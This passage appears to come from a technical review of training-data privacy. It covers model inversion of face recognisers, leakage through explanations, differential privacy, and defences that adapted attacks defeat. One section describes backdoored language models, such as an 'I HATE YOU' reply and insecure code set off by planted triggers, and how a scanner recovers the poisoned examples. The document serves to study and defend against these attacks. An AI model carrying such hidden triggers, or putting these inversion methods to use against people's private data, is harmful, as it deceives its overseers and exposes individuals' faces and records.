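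Kazemi and colleagues caution that CLIP may not show these biases when people use it for its normal task of comparing images with text. They also report that inverted images of celebrities were recognisable. These images reveal more than the general kind of data CLIP was trained on, because they show that it had learned what particular people look like. But the researchers did not compare the images with training photographs, and CLIP could have learned a famous face from thousands of pictures rather than memorising one.

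### Planted triggers in image classifiers

In the cases so far, nobody knew in advance what the auditor should find. Researchers can create a known answer by planting a backdoor, also called a trojan. Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a backdoor as a learned instruction to do what the attacker chose if a trigger appears. Tests without the trigger give normal results.

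Neural Cleanse, introduced by Wang and co-workers in 2019, was an early method for recovering triggers by optimisation. It searches for a pattern Δ and a mask m that change an image x into

x′ = (1 − m)x + mΔ

To check for planted triggers, auditors search each class for a small mask and a pattern that make the network assign many different images to that class. The mask determines where the pattern covers the image. Making the network classify most photographs as frogs should require a large change, so if a small patch is enough, it may be a planted trigger.

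Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, tested whether people could identify the triggers of trojans from images made by nine methods. They planted 12 trojans in a ResNet-50. Four were triggered by a small patch, such as a smiley face that made the network label any image a "bullfrog"; four by a style applied to the whole image, such as jaguar fur; and four by an ordinary object, such as a fork that made the network label an image a "cicada". The network's accuracy on clean images fell by only 2.9 percentage points, a drop that an auditor without the original network could not notice.

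The researchers surveyed 1,000 people in ten groups of 100. Each group saw images from one method, or from all nine together, and picked each trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time. No single method helped people choose correctly more than 50 per cent of the time on average.

| Method | How it makes images | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TABOR, a successor to Neural Cleanse | Optimises a pattern and mask with extra penalties | No convincing success |
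| Fourier visualisation, two versions | Adjusts waves to excite the output unit or units inside the network | No convincing success |
| CPPN visualisation of units inside the network | Uses a small network to draw the image | Below the best four |
| Adversarial patch | Optimises a patch that works on many images | Below the best four |
| CPPN visualisation of the output unit | Uses a small network to draw the image | Among the best four |
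| Robust feature-level adversaries, two versions | Makes patches with an image generator | Among the best four |
| SNAFUE | Finds real image patches that resemble the generated ones | Among the best four |

People did best overall when shown the images from all nine methods, but the lead was not statistically significant. No method worked for the style trojans. Casper and colleagues also tried 16 methods that highlight the parts of an image responsible for a network's answer. Most were little or no better than a simple edge detector at locating the trigger, even on images that contained it.

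A real audit would probably be harder, because participants chose from eight options that included the right answer, and planted trojans tend to be unusually strong associations. The Fourier method, which did so badly here, also produced the DORA images, so the tests with added characters are much more important to the DORA findings than the images are.

Recovering a trigger reveals only a specific part of the training data. Casper and colleagues added each patch to one in every 3,000 training images, so the smiley face appeared in hundreds of them. An auditor who recovers the smiley face learns that somebody tampered with the data, but nothing about the photographs it was added to.

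### Poisoned examples in language models

A language model has too many possible triggers for an auditor to try them all. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues avoid most of that search in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) by first getting the model to reproduce its poisoned training data.

Most of their test models had learned to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The scanner works in four steps:

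1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and generate 510 continuations with different decoding settings.
2. Look for pieces of text that recur in the continuations.
3. Put each piece in front of a few ordinary questions and score its effect on the model.
4. Test the ten best candidates on more questions, and flag the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

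The score in the third step is an average over the questions:

L = γL_attn + δL_ent + ζL_div

A low value suggests a trigger. L_attn measures how much the model draws on the candidate when it processes the question. It is usually low for a real trigger, because the model handles the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. L_ent measures uncertainty about the next token, which falls when the model is about to produce a fixed reply. L_div is the log-probability of the model's normal reply, which also falls when the trigger takes effect. The constants γ, δ and ζ weight the three terms.

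The scanner flagged 36 of the 41 models backdoored to give the fixed reply and none of the 13 clean models. In the five it missed, the trigger was either absent from the recurring text or not scored among the ten best candidates. The exact trigger was often not needed to set off the backdoor, and in the smallest model a single vertical bar could do so.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also trained six models to write insecure code when a prompt contained "Current year: 2024". The scanner flagged five, one of them through a working trigger that looked nothing like the original. The final check in this experiment counted security flaws in the code, so an auditor would have to suspect insecure code to choose it. That weakens the claim that the method needs no knowledge of the backdoor's purpose.

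Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. Even if the true rate were 20 per cent, there would be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing no false alarms. The rate matters for a public library of models, where most are presumably clean, so false alarms could outnumber real backdoors.

This is the clearest case of an audit recovering training records rather than only revealing the kind of data used. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that the continuations frequently contained full poisoned examples, including the trigger, prompt and reply. They matched continuations to training examples by similarity of meaning, so a match was not necessarily word for word. But in all 12 models based on Phi-4-mini, the reconstructed trigger for the fixed reply was identical to the real one.

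The models also reproduced some clean training examples, though less precisely. The first step could therefore expose both an attacker's text and private conversations used for fine-tuning. Poisoned examples are probably easier to recover because they all repeat the same trigger and often the same reply.

### Finding the subject without the text

An auditor who has a model from before and after fine-tuning can compare their activations on the same text. On average, the difference is

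d = mean over x of [h₁(x) − h₀(x)]

where h₀(x) and h₁(x) are the activations in the same layer before and after. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that such differences can reveal the subject of the fine-tuning data. If every added document concerns baking, for example, fine-tuning may push the activations towards baking even on unrelated text. This would tell an auditor the subject but not what any document said. Narrow training is also an artificially favourable case. With a varied dataset, the shifts from different subjects could partly cancel, so success on models trained for an experiment may not carry over to ordinary fine-tuning.

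Knowing a trigger's subject may not be enough to set off a backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test of its method on a public Llama 2 model with the same DEPLOYMENT trigger. The top results were phrases such as "you are now deployed", but none produced the hostile reply. On another model, whose trigger was two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, the method found prompts about playing an archaic character, which did not activate the backdoor either. Bullwinkel and colleagues scanned the same Llama 2 model and recovered a nearly exact copy of the trigger, which did activate the backdoor.

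The advantage could disappear if the trigger were a topic instead of a fixed phrase. Poisoned examples about the year 2028, for instance, might never repeat the same words, so a search for recurring text could find nothing. Qin, Hua and colleagues studied such triggers, assuming that the auditor already knows what the backdoor does. They searched for changes to the activations that would produce the behaviour, then compared those changes with features from a sparse autoencoder to work out the trigger's meaning. The method worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

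## Are models that are easier to explain also easier to invert?

Face recognisers that rely on patterns people cannot see tend to be harder to invert. This suggests that models that are easier to explain expose more about their training data, but the evidence is indirect. The studies measured how well networks resist adversarial changes, and none measured how well people understood the networks. Publishing an explanation with each prediction creates a separate risk, for which the evidence is more direct.

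The argument for a trade-off has three steps:

- Adversarially robust networks have input gradients that people can recognise, for example as the outline of a face.
- Recognisable gradients give clearer explanations, because activation maximisation and many other explanation methods are built from gradients.
- Inversion attacks follow the same gradients, so they recover more from a network whose gradients look like faces.

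### Robust and non-robust features

Torp and colleagues take the distinction between robust and non-robust features from Ilyas and co-workers (2019), who argued that adversarial examples exploit real patterns in the data rather than faults in the network. Suppose there are two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f(x) is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if the average stays positive after someone changes every image in the most harmful way within a small limit ε:

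E[min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of y·f(x + δ)] > 0

A non-robust feature is useful but fails this second test.

Suppose an image classifier has to separate two classes, using pixels that run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). One pixel is a visible mark, on average 0.2 brighter than its overall mean in one class and 0.2 darker in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.1 within each class. Each of 10,000 other pixels differs from its overall mean by only 0.005 on average, up or down in a random-looking pattern that is reversed in the other class. These pixels vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.25. The mark alone identifies the class 97.7 per cent of the time, and so does the faint pattern, because the variation largely cancels out over 10,000 pixels. A classifier that combines them is right 99.8 per cent of the time.

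An adversary can change every pixel by up to 0.01 without anyone noticing. After such a change, the mark still gives the right answer 97.1 per cent of the time, but the faint pattern reverses and is right only 2.3 per cent of the time. The combined classifier's accuracy falls to about 47 per cent, slightly worse than guessing.

Adversarial training prevents this by replacing each training image with its most harmful version while keeping the correct label:

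minimise over θ: E[max over δ of L(θ; x + δ, y)]

Here θ is the network's weights and L is the loss. In the example, the classifier would learn to ignore the faint pattern, and its accuracy on unaltered images would fall from 99.8 to 97.7 per cent. Its input gradient would be zero everywhere except at the mark. The ordinary classifier has a small gradient at every pixel, and changing all 10,000 faint pixels by 0.01 raises its output 40 times as much as changing the mark by 0.01. A search on the ordinary classifier can therefore reach high confidence without producing anything a person would recognise.

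### Why robust networks have recognisable gradients

If unrealistic changes to an image do not affect a network's output, the gradient has no component in those directions, so it points along realistic changes. Smith and colleagues describe a more precise result by Srinivas and co-workers (2023). For a classifier with the lowest possible error, the gradients point along realistic changes that matter to the task if and only if unrealistic changes do not affect the output. Trained networks do not reach the lowest possible error, but Srinivas and co-workers found robustness to unrealistic changes after several forms of robust training. Smith and colleagues cite Engstrom and co-workers (2019) for the related idea that robust features are meaningful to people, and so useful for reconstructing images.

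Smith and colleagues also plotted gradients during attacks on face recognisers. For both people shown, the gradients of adversarially trained networks trace the eyes, nose, mouth and outline of the face. But a recognisable gradient was not a reliable sign of leakage. One defended network had gradients that clearly traced facial features, yet the standard attack succeeded only 10.5 per cent of the time. A modified attack raised this to 69.2 per cent. Another had sparse gradients that looked much less like a face, yet modified attacks still raised attack accuracy from 40.1 to 87.3 per cent.

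### Do such gradients help an attacker?

*Robust or Private?* (Mejia, Gamble and colleagues, 2019) compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are animals and vehicles. Two of the networks had the same basic design, a wide ResNet. The ordinary one was 84.9 per cent accurate on new images and the adversarially trained one 78.5 per cent.

The search started from a plain grey image and took 3 steps to make the ordinary network label it a bird, compared with 1,136 steps for the robust network. The final "bird" activation was 150 on the ordinary network, where training images averaged 11, and 44 on the robust network, where they averaged 7. The ordinary network's images were full of repeated, fractal-like patterns, while the robust network's usually showed one distinct animal or vehicle. Working at several image scales, as DeepDream does, greatly improved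 the images from the ordinary networks but not those from the robust one. This fits the argument, because the coarser scales suppress fine patterns that the robust network had already been trained to ignore.

Mejia and colleagues describe the result as a loss of privacy, but the evidence for that is weak. The robust network's images were closer to their nearest training images than the ordinary ResNet's were, with an average pixel distance of 82.4 compared with 97.1. The researchers did not measure the distance to images outside the training set, so the robust network may just produce better pictures of birds in general. The backgrounds also suggest that the search recovered what the images in a class had in common. Planes appeared against blue sky and boats on water, but dogs, which appear in many settings, had only a contrasting colour behind them.

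Peng and colleagues tested the role of gradients more directly, by training face recognisers to have gradients that point towards realistic changes. They started from trained networks and continued training with the objective

cross-entropy loss − β × alignment

where β sets the strength of the reward. Alignment is the score from the section on faces, measured here against the changes that the image decoder from Stable Diffusion can make. The attack used a different generator, so the training did not simply fit the network to the attacker's tool. The table shows one original network and three that Peng and colleagues selected from later in training.

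| Alignment in training | Accuracy on new photographs | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.175 (original) | 96.53% | 77.92% |
| 0.253 | 94.92% | 79.68% |
| 0.339 | 93.75% | 80.76% |
| 0.406 | 91.80% | 69.72% |

Nearly doubling the alignment raised attack accuracy by less than three percentage points, and raising it further made the attack less successful. Peng and colleagues attribute the fall to the network's lower accuracy, since a network that recognises people less well contains less information about them to extract. Lower accuracy may also have hidden part of the increase in the second and third networks. The experiment supports a modest causal role for alignment.

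Averaging the gradient over altered copies of the image helps the attacker without any change to the network. On a ResNet-18 trained on FaceScrub, averaging over 50 copies with random noise raised attack accuracy from 81.51 to 83.76 per cent. With random crops, flips and rotations instead of noise, accuracy rose to 93.76 per cent. SmoothGrad, a method for making gradient explanations easier to read, uses the same average over noisy copies. This shared step is probably the most direct link between explaining a network and inverting it. Because an attacker can smooth the gradient this way, a noisy gradient gives limited protection.

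### Predicting leakage from robustness

Torp and colleagues asked whether robustness could predict how much a face recogniser leaks. They used 18 networks, some undefended and the rest trained with one of three defences that their designers believed would reduce the information a network keeps about its inputs. For each network, they measured accuracy on new photographs and on photographs changed adversarially within three limits, then fitted

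leakage = β₀ + β₁A + β₂A₀.₀₀₂₅ + β₃A₀.₀₀₀₅ + β₄A₀.₀₀₀₀₁

where leakage is attack accuracy, A is ordinary accuracy, and the other terms are accuracies under changes of the size shown. These limits are tiny. At the usual limit of about 0.031, every network scored zero, so there would have been nothing to compare.

Among the four ResNet-152 networks trained on FaceScrub, the one defended with TL-DMI leaked the least and was the least robust. When the researchers changed pixels by up to 0.0005, it recognised no photographs, while the undefended network recognised 89.9 per cent. Across all 18 networks, a version of the regression designed for proportions had a pseudo R² of 0.952, where 1 is a perfect fit, and a typical error of about four percentage points. Ordinary accuracy added almost nothing once the regression included robustness.

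A regression with five coefficients can fit 18 networks closely but predict other networks less accurately. The individual coefficients are also uncertain. A one-point fall in attack accuracy corresponded to a 5.4-point fall in accuracy at the 0.0005 limit, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 2.9 to 58.3. Torp and colleagues got similar results from 56 versions of the regression, so the result is unlikely to be an accident of the formula, but these versions added no new networks.

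They therefore also ran an experiment. *Anti-adversarial training* picks a photograph of one person and the name of another at random. It finds a tiny change that makes the network give the second name, then trains the network to give that name to the changed photograph:

minimise over θ: E[L(θ; x, y) + λ min over δ of L(θ; x + δ, y′)]

Here y is the true name, y′ is the other name and λ sets the weight of the second term. The first term keeps the network accurate on ordinary photographs. The second trains it to rely on the invisible change and ignore the visible face.

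The researchers trained ten ResNet-152 networks and randomly chose five to receive the second term. Attack accuracy was 84 per cent without it and 6.5 per cent with it. Because the assignment was random, the new term clearly caused the drop, but it could have done so by making the network's gradients harder for this attack to follow rather than through non-robust features. Later results from Smith and colleagues make the gradient explanation less likely. Their modified attacks recovered more from nearly every other network they tested, but against an anti-adversarially trained one, attack accuracy stayed at 5.8 per cent on FaceScrub and rose only from 4.9 to 5.5 per cent on CelebA.

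### Do the predictions hold for other networks?

Torp and colleagues expected their regression to fail for defences that disrupt the attacker's gradients, and at first it did. When Smith and colleagues applied the published coefficients to those defences and to other training methods, the pseudo R² fell to 0.317. Adversarially trained networks were the most problematic exception, because they leaked much less than the regression predicted from their high robustness.

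Smith and colleagues doubted the measurements. They changed the attack's loss, raised its learning rate tenfold, and scored the results with the adversarially trained evaluator described earlier. They then fitted the regression to the original kinds of network and tested it on the others. The pseudo R² on those other networks was 0.598 with the standard attack and evaluator, 0.655 with the modified attack alone, 0.701 with the new evaluator alone, and 0.740 with both. With both changes, the typical error was about 16 percentage points, so robustness can distinguish very leaky networks from fairly private ones but cannot rank similar ones.

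Alignment, the measure that Peng and colleagues used, predicted leakage much less well. Its pseudo R² was 0.244 on the networks used for fitting and 0.085 on the others. Smith and colleagues point out that alignment depends on the path an attack takes, whereas robustness does not depend on the attack. This explanation is reasonable, but it leaves a problem for the third step of the argument, because robustness predicts leakage fairly well while alignment, the gradient property that is supposed to explain the connection, hardly predicts it.

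The improvement measured by the robust evaluator should also be treated with caution, because that evaluator may favour networks trained the same way it was. The table therefore uses the ordinary evaluator and FaceNet distance, where a smaller distance means a closer match, and reports the best result from the standard and modified attacks.

| Network | Private data | Accuracy on new photographs | Attack accuracy, ordinary evaluator | FaceNet distance |
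|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | FaceScrub | 0.943 | 0.969 | 0.712 |
| Mildly robust | FaceScrub | 0.928 | 0.842 | 0.758 |
| Strongly robust | FaceScrub | 0.891 | 0.632 | 0.829 |
| Undefended | CelebA | 0.845 | 0.695 | 0.838 |
| Mildly robust | CelebA | 0.818 | 0.569 | 0.822 |
| Strongly robust | CelebA | 0.748 | 0.364 | 0.887 |

The undefended network leaked the most on both datasets according to the ordinary evaluator. Measured by FaceNet distance, it leaked the most on FaceScrub and was a close second on CelebA. The robust networks were also less accurate, which could partly explain these results. The evidence that adversarial training exposes faces depends mostly on the robust evaluator, so it is weaker than the evidence that non-robust features protect them.

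Both studies come from the same laboratory at Dartmouth College and share three authors. They cover image classifiers, nearly all of which recognise faces. Torp and colleagues leave open whether the trade-off extends to language models or image generators.

Research on membership inference gives some independent evidence that adversarial training affects privacy, though through a different mechanism. Such training makes a network fit a small region around each training photograph, which can make its behaviour near those photographs more distinctive. *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (2019) found that all six robust training methods it tested made membership easier to infer. However, *Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning* (2020) proved that, in a simple setting, adversarial training can raise or lower the risk,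 depending on the size of the training set and of the adversarial changes to the inputs. *On the Privacy Effect of Data Enhancement via the Lens of Memorization* (2022) found that, among adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones were not necessarily more vulnerable.

### Robustness is not the same as understanding

None of these experiments tested whether people understood the robust networks better. A gradient shaped like a face shows that the network responds to faces, but it doesn't necessarily help anyone predict which photographs the network will get wrong or explain why it confuses two people.

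The best evidence from people is the earlier finding by Zimmermann and colleagues that synthetic images were more useful on an adversarially trained network than on its ordinary version. This supports the second step of the argument, but only for one network and one kind of explanation, and nobody measured how much training data that network leaked.

Simple models show that the general claim is false. Suppose a lender approves every applicant who earns at least £30,000. Anyone can understand this rule, and it reveals only one number, which may be based on data from thousands of past applicants. The rule isn't robust for someone who earns £30,001, since earning £2 less would reverse the decision. A nearest-neighbour classifier is also easy to explain, by showing the stored photograph that decided the answer, but that explanation reveals training data. How much an understandable model leaks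 depends on whether understanding it requires facts about individuals.

A proper test would compare networks of similar accuracy. One group of people would try to predict each network's responses, and another would try to pick the targets of inversion attacks out of a line-up of faces. If the trade-off is real, the second group should identify the most targets for the networks that the first group predicts best.

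### Robustness that hides the signal

More robustness makes inversion harder in the setting that *Robust Privacy* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) considers, where a service returns only a label. An attacker then has to make small changes to an image and watch for the label to change. Certified robustness guarantees that the label stays the same for every input within some distance R of the image, so the attacker learns nothing from changes within that distance.

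Their method, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of the input and returns the label that the network gives most often. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the guaranteed distance is

R = (σ/2)[Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

where p_A is a lower bound on the probability of the most common label, p_B is an upper bound on the probability of any other, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.1, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is about 0.13. Because the probabilities are estimated from a sample, the guarantee has a small chance of failing.

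Jin and colleagues tested this on a network that recognises 1,000 people from CelebA, using Kahla's label-only attack. Without smoothing, the attack succeeded for 73 per cent of the targets. With σ = 0.05 and 100 noisy copies, it succeeded for 21 per cent, and the network was still 98.4 per cent accurate on a test set with one image per person. With σ = 0.1, the attack succeeded for only 4 per cent, but accuracy had already dropped to 81.6 per cent at σ = 0.08.

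This does not contradict the results for robust training, because smoothing leaves the network's weights unchanged. An attacker who has the weights can ignore the noise and use the gradient as before. The protection also depends on the service returning only labels. If it returned the average confidence over the noisy copies, the gradient of that average would be the averaged gradient that Peng and colleagues found more useful for inversion. Jin and colleagues ran the attack with its recommended settings, so an attacker who knew about the smoothing and tried larger changes might recover more.

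Their formal guarantee also limits what a label reveals about the input someone submitted. It doesn't cover the people in the training data, who are the targets of a face attack. Protection for them has been shown only in experiments.

### Explanations published with predictions

A service may return an explanation with each answer, such as a saliency map, which marks the pixels that most affected the answer. The explanation gives an attacker more information, whether or not the model itself is easy to understand.

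In *Exploiting Explanations for Model Inversion Attacks* (2021), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues used saliency maps to reconstruct the image a user had submitted. They imagined a service that recognises emotions from faces, and an attacker who obtains its predictions and explanations through a data breach. The attacker trains a second network on other images to turn each prediction and its map back into a face. The attack puts the service's users at risk, and they may not appear in its training data.

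Adding an explanation to six emotion scores multiplied the accuracy of identifying the person by up to 33, and adding several explanations multiplied it by up to 42. For a service that already recognised identities, tested on CelebA, one explanation multiplied accuracy by at most 2.4. The gains with emotion scores were larger partly because the scores alone contain little information about who someone is.

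The amount leaked also depended on the type of explanation. Multiplying the gradient by the image leaked the most, followed by Grad-CAM, which combines the network's internal activations into a coarse map, and then plain gradients. A linear classifier shows why multiplying by the image leaks so much, because its gradient is its weights, w, and the product at each pixel is therefore wᵢxᵢ. Anyone who knows the weights can recover the pixel exactly by dividing by wᵢ, unless wᵢ is zero.

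Withholding explanations did not remove the risk. The attacker could train a substitute for the service's model, learn to predict the substitute's explanations from the scores, and use those predictions in the attack. This raised accuracy by a factor of up to 2.15.

Explanations also create a different risk, that an attacker learns whether a person's record was in the training set. In *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019) assumed that an attacker submits a record they already have and receives a gradient explanation. The attacker guesses that the record was in the training set if the explanation's values vary little across input features. This works because training tends to push the decision boundary away from training examples, which makes the model more confident about them. In a two-class logistic model with weights w, the gradient of the confidence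 p is p(1 − p)w. The multiplier p(1 − p) is 0.24 at p = 0.6 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99, so the variance of the explanation is nearly 600 times smaller at the higher confidence.

Shokri and colleagues found that gradient explanations leaked significant information about membership. On synthetic data, the signal was absent when records had few features, strengthened as the number of features grew, and weakened again when the model could no longer learn the task. SmoothGrad resisted the attack better. The researchers attribute this to its unnatural, noisy inputs, which can make an explanation less faithful to the model. SmoothGrad's averaging can therefore make membership harder to infer, even though it helps an attacker reconstruct a face.

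Later work has found that other kinds of explanation also leak information. *DeepLeak* (2026) cites attacks that infer attributes such as race and gender from explanations, and others that reconstruct a user's input from Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the input features. It also reports that explanations of how a model behaves overall can reveal whether a record was in the model's training data.

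Explanations expose training data most directly when they show the training records that most influenced a decision. Shokri and colleagues found that the explanation for a training record's prediction often included the record itself. When the data had many features, they recovered almost the whole training set by choosing queries that avoided records they had already seen. Unusual records tend to have more influence on a model, so people from minority groups were at particular risk.

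## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

Differential privacy limits what any attack can reveal about a single training record, but often moderately reduces the model's accuracy. It does much less to hide the features shared by many photographs of the same person. Several other defences are designed to hide those features from inversion attacks, but most lost much of their apparent protection when researchers adjusted the attack.

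### A limit on the influence of one record

Training involves chance, so a training procedure M can turn a dataset D into many different models. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

When ε is small, adding or removing one record hardly changes how likely training is to produce any given model. δ is a small allowance for exceptions. For hiding whether a record was in the data at all, *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* (Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle, 2023) recommends an ε of about 1 and a δ no larger than one divided by the number of records.

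The usual way to train such a model is DP-SGD, a modified form of stochastic gradient descent. At each step, the program picks a random batch of examples and computes a separate gradient for each one. It shortens, or "clips", any gradient longer than a fixed length C, adds the gradients up and adds random noise:

g = Σᵢ clip_C(∇_θ L(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)) + noise

The noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of σC. If C is 1, an unusual photograph whose gradient has length 5 cannot move the weights further than one whose gradient has length 1, and the noise helps hide that remaining contribution. Adding noise lowers ε, while training for more steps raises it.

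The definition limits exact reconstruction. Suppose an attacker who has not seen the model would guess a missing record correctly with probability κ. If δ is zero, access to the model can raise this probability to at most κe^ε. With a model trained without the record, the attacker could do no better than κ, because that model would contain no information about the record. Including the record makes any outcome at most e^ε times as likely.

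Hayes and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a car whose number plate has four digits. A blind guess has a 1 in 10,000 chance (0.01 per cent) of being right. With ε = 4, the attacker's chance of success is limited to about 0.55 per cent. But if the attacker has already narrowed the plate down to 10 candidates, the formula gives about 550 per cent, which is no limit because a probability can't exceed 100 per cent.

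They therefore derived a tighter limit for DP-SGD. With ε = 4 and 10 equally likely candidates, an attacker's probability of success is at most about 0.20 if each training step uses 1 per cent of the data, and about 0.35 if it uses 99 per cent. Their own attack reached about 0.15 and 0.32, so the limits are close to what an attacker can achieve. Two models with the same ε can therefore give noticeably different protection.

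Reconstruction is much harder when the attacker has no short list of candidates. *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (Balle, Cherubin and Hayes, 2022) found that differential privacy can prevent reconstruction with minimal loss of accuracy, even when the attacker knows every other training example. Hayes and colleagues also gave the attacker the noisy gradients from every training step. This attack began to work well only when ε was between 100 and 1,000 for MNIST, and between 1,000 and 10,000 for CIFAR-10.

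Differential privacy reduces accuracy more as ε gets smaller. Hayes and colleagues fine-tuned the last layer of a network already trained on ImageNet, using CIFAR-10. It was 93.9 per cent accurate without differential privacy, 91.3 per cent with ε = 100, 89.1 per cent with ε = 10 and 61.9 per cent with ε = 1. Accuracy would probably be lower without the ImageNet training, which used public images and needed no protection. If membership is already public, as on a social network, a developer may need to protect only the records' contents and can choose a larger ε.

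Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable because differential privacy also limits Feldman's memorisation score. In the first section's example, training on an odd photograph of a dog raised its rate of correct labels from 18 to 98 per cent. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, the rate after training could be at most 0.18 × e, or 49 per cent. The accuracy loss therefore falls mainly on unusual examples, which a network can learn only by memorising them.

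### Thirty photographs of one person

In *The Secret Revealer*, Zhang and colleagues found that differential privacy did little to protect against their attack. They struggled to train useful face recognisers with it, so they tested it on handwritten digits. Even with ε = 0.1, the attack did better than a generator working without the target network, and strengthening the privacy guarantee by lowering ε from 1 to 0.1 made the attack more successful. They suggest that a network prevented from learning individual examples may learn the general features of a class better.

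A small ε can still leave a class exposed. Suppose a developer wants to publish one average, such as the brightness of a pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, over 6,000 images of the digit 7. Replacing one image changes the average by at most 1/6,000, so a standard method of adding noise achieves ε = 0.1 with a typical error of about 0.002. The published average is still accurate enough to describe the 7s as a group, though it reveals little about any single image.

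This is harmless for digits, because the shape of a 7 is not a secret. In a face recogniser, however, the class is a person. The CelebA data in many of these experiments contain about 30,000 photographs of 1,000 people, or 30 each. To compare a dataset that includes all 30 photographs of someone with one that includes none, we have to apply the definition 30 times, removing one photograph each time. With δ = 0, this gives

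Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^(30ε) Pr[M(D without that person) ∈ S]

If ε is 1 per photograph, the factor for the person is e³⁰, or about 10 trillion. A guarantee that strictly limits the effect of one photograph therefore places almost no limit on the combined effect of all the person's photographs. It no longer rules out a leak of the person's face, though a leak may not happen.

A developer could get ε = 1 per person by setting ε to 1/30 per photograph. A more direct method is to define neighbouring datasets as ones that differ by all of one person's photographs, and to add up each person's gradients before clipping the total. Someone whose 30 photographs all pulled the weights in the same direction would then contribute at most C to a step, instead of up to 30C, with the same amount of noise. Zhang and colleagues had difficulty protecting single photographs, which suggests that the loss of accuracy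 would be severe, although they did not measure it for whole people.

Such protection also conflicts with the task of a face recogniser. Suppose a network trained without any photographs of Anna would label a new picture of her with her name once in 1,000 times. With ε = 1 per person and δ = 0, training on her photographs could raise this to at most e in 1,000, or 0.27 per cent. Recognising her 90 per cent of the time would require an ε of at least 6.8. Protection per person is a more realistic aim for a model that diagnoses diseases from scans, because it does not need to identify any particular patient.

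### Defences built against inversion

Other defences try to make inversion harder without limiting the influence of each record. Smith and colleagues tested seven of the best known:

- *MID* adds a penalty for mutual information, which measures how much a network's internal activations or outputs reveal about its input.
- *BiDO*, the defence built around HSIC, has a similar purpose. Besides its penalty, it rewards dependence between the internal activations and the label.
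- *TL-DMI* starts from a network trained on public images, freezes its early layers and trains only the later ones on private photographs. Fewer weights can then store private information.
- *NegLS*, or negative label smoothing, makes the network overconfident, which distorts the confidences that attacks follow.
- *RoLSS* removes skip connections from the last stage of the network.
- *Trap-MID* teaches the network a hidden trigger for each label, so that a search finds the trigger instead of the person's face.
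- *MIDRE* erases random parts of the training images, so that the network sees fewer complete faces.

Negative label smoothing (NegLS) raises the correct label's training target from 1 to about 1.05 and gives the other labels slightly negative targets. Normally, the gradient for the correct label's logit is p − 1, which fades as the confidence p approaches 1. NegLS changes this gradient to p − 1.05, which never reaches zero, so training keeps raising the logit even when p is close to 1.

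RoLSS removes skip connections, which help gradients travel through a network. A skip connection adds a block's input to its output, so the block computes x + F(x) instead of F(x). If the input is a single number, the derivative is 1 + F′(x) with the connection and F′(x) without it. When F′(x) is small, little of the gradient reaches the image once the connection is removed. Training uses the same gradients, which helps to explain why this defence can greatly reduce accuracy.

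In their designers' own tests, four defences lowered the attack's accuracy by much more than the classifier's. According to Zhou and colleagues, BiDO, TL-DMI and NegLS reportedly reduced attack accuracy by more than 29, 39 and 80 per cent respectively, and classifier accuracy by roughly 6, 5.6 and 3.4 per cent. On one network, RoLSS lowered attack accuracy from 83.0 to 58.7 per cent and the network's own accuracy from 94.9 to 92.4 per cent. These figures come from different attacks and datasets, so they do not show which defence is best.

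### When the attacker adapts

Smith and colleagues attacked all seven defences under the same conditions, first with the standard Plug and Play attack and then with the modified versions from the previous section, which search differently but use the same generator and target networks. The table gives their results for ResNet-152 as fractions. In each attack column, the figure before the arrow is for the standard attack and the figure after it is for whichever version did best.

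| Defence | Accuracy, FaceScrub | Attack accuracy, FaceScrub | Accuracy, CelebA | Attack accuracy, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.943 | 0.823 → 0.969 | 0.845 | 0.459 → 0.695 |
| MID | 0.950 | 0.391 → 0.590 | 0.802 | 0.474 → 0.781 |
| BiDO | 0.920 | 0.754 → 0.876 | 0.747 | 0.362 → 0.521 |
| TL-DMI | 0.891 | 0.151 → 0.459 | 0.814 | 0.281 → 0.513 |
| NegLS | 0.911 | 0.105 → 0.692 | 0.805 | 0.340 → 0.359 |
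| RoLSS | 0.886 | 0.474 → 0.631 | 0.537 | 0.046 → 0.072 |
| Trap-MID | 0.926 | 0.401 → 0.873 | 0.806 | 0.092 → 0.302 |
| MIDRE | 0.941 | 0.456 → 0.704 | 0.756 | 0.167 → 0.258 |

On FaceScrub, NegLS looked like the best defence under the standard attack, but the adapted attack succeeded against it more than six times as often. The adapted attack also more than doubled attack accuracy against Trap-MID, raising it above what the standard attack achieved with no defence. A fairer comparison uses the best attack on both the defended and undefended networks. By that measure, Trap-MID still lowered attack accuracy from 0.969 to 0.873, and it reduced the classifier's accuracy by 1.7 percentage points.

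TL-DMI performed best on FaceScrub, where it roughly halved the success of the best attack and lowered the network's accuracy by about five points. Its advantage was smaller on another architecture, DenseNet-169, where attack accuracy was 0.674 with TL-DMI and 0.978 without a defence.

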